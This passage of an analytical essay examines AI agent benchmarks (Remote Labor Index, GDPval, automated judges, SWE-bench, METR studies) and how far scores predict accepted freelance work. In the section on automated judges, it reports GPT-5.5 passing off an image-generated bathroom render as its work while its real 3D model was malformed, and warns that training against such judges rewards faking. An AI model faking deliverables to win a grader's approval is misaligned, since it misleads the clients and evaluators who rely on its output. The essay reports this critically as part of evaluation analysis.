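Those rates are out of date. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic announced the current leader, Fable 5.2, on 9 November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Anthropic's comparison gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, that is about 99, 51 and 50 successes, so second and third place differ by one project.

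Better working conditions explain part of the rise. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work before delivery. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models, because it costs more to run. But more time and software weren't enough by themselves, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and completed only about 4% of projects.

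A rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that an agent could replace 41.3% of freelancers, because the index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, as well as work such as search-engine optimisation, whose results take time to appear. It also leans towards design, video and audio, because the judges must be able to see or hear the result in a web browser.

### Experts choosing between two versions

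GDPval covers more ordinary office work. OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task might be to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human's without being told which was which. The comparison wasn't fully blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

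At the launch in autumn 2025, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties, so experts preferred its work more than twice as often as the human's. An equally good human would score about 57% on this measure, because ties count in the model's favour.

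Its close relative GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval but completed only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index. People judged both, so automatic grading can't explain the gap. But the tasks differ. GDPval's mostly call for text and office documents, include all the necessary information, and take a person about seven hours each. When OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context, something employees routinely do. Some tasks have also become easier since they were written. One requires a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

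### Replacing the human judge

For each model, OpenAI collected nine expert comparisons on each of the 220 tasks. At the paper's average review cost of $86, that could come to about $170,000 per model. OpenAI therefore trained a grading model, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. A laboratory could use such a grader after each change to its agent, which would be too expensive with panels of lawyers and engineers.

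Agreement on single comparisons doesn't guarantee an accurate overall score, even if a difference of five points seems small. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens both versions in the proper software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The team adjusted the judge until it matched the human results for four earlier models, then applied it to two new ones.

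| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as humans did, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.90, but it gave the two new models success rates more than twice as high as the human evaluation did.

Even a fairly accurate judge will do this when success is rare. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time about both good and bad work. If an agent completes 5 of 100 projects, the judge accepts an average of 4.5 of those and 9.5 of the 95 failures, and so reports a 14% success rate. For an agent that completes 10, it reports 18%. The judge ranks the two agents correctly, but the second completes twice as many projects and scores only four percentage points higher. If the true rate were 50%, the two kinds of error would cancel and the judge would report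 50%.

The ranking of agents is reliable only if the judge makes the same errors with every agent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and using such software is among current agents' weakest skills. An automated judge will therefore favour an agent that fakes its renders over one that models the room honestly but produces a less attractive picture, and training agents to score well with that judge would encourage faking.

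### Do the higher-scoring models also do better paid work?

A few models have both an index result and a score from an automatically graded test. Digital Applied (2026) lists the SWE-bench Verified scores as of June. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from ARC Prize's standard scaffold.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | ARC-AGI-3 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | – | 8.3% |
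| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | – | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 81.2% | 41.3% |

The scores differ widely between tests, as expected when one test involves a bug fix of a few dozen lines and another a week's design work. In both pairs, the models rank in the same order. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also gives this order, with Fable 5.2 at about 174 and GPT-6 Astra at about 169, though their uncertainty ranges overlap. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on both the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and legal tasks that a language model grades against a list of facts.

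This evidence is encouraging but limited. The table allows only two comparisons, and one is between two models from the same company, where the more expensive model could be expected to win on both tests. There is also a known exception. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the simulated vending machine test and Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth, which would have misled anyone choosing between them for freelance work.

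### Gains that arrive late

In October 2025, the best models solved at least three-quarters of SWE-bench Verified, while the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects. Most of the rise on the software test had happened while the freelance index was still near zero. Over the following year the index rose more than sixteenfold, while scores on the software test could rise by only about 20 points.

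A delay like this can occur even if the test is accurate. Suppose a client accepts a project only if all ten of its parts are good enough, and the agent has the same independent chance of getting each part right. At 70% per part, it completes 2.8% of projects. At 83% it completes about 16%, and at 91.5% about 41%. The per-part figures are invented, but the resulting completion rates roughly match the index's history, even though the agent's skill at each part improves only moderately. A test that scored each part separately would have shown steady progress while clients were still rejecting nearly every project.

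The same reasoning applies to METR's review of code that passed automatic tests but lacked documentation or proper tests of its own. METR saw agents making some progress on these requirements too, and thought their performance on them might be improving about as fast as their automatic scores, but lagging behind. If so, automatic scores help predict what work clients will later accept.

The main support for using the tests as forecasts is that benchmark progress proved relevant to paid work within about a year of the 2.5% result. Brand and Burnham expected AI to become more useful in practice as scores on the index and GDPval rose, though more for taking on separate tasks than for replacing whole jobs. Some developers also gave up paid hours rather than work without AI, which is stronger evidence that they valued it than a survey answer would be.

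However, nearly every measure of AI has risen since 2025, so two of them rising together is weak evidence that one predicts the other. Test scores are also of little use for predicting timing. No one could tell from a score of 95% on bug fixes whether the Remote Labor Index would reach 20% or 40% by November. Nor can we tell from the length of a job when agents will be able to do it. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, and GDPval's win rates did fall with task length, but success on the Remote Labor Index was no lower for longer projects. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music.

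Employers still lack a recent, trustworthy measurement of how much time AI saves. METR's latest experiment used tools from late 2025, but METR regards the result as unreliable. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and others that assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Both will become more expensive as AI improves, because developers working without AI must be paid for the extra hours they take.
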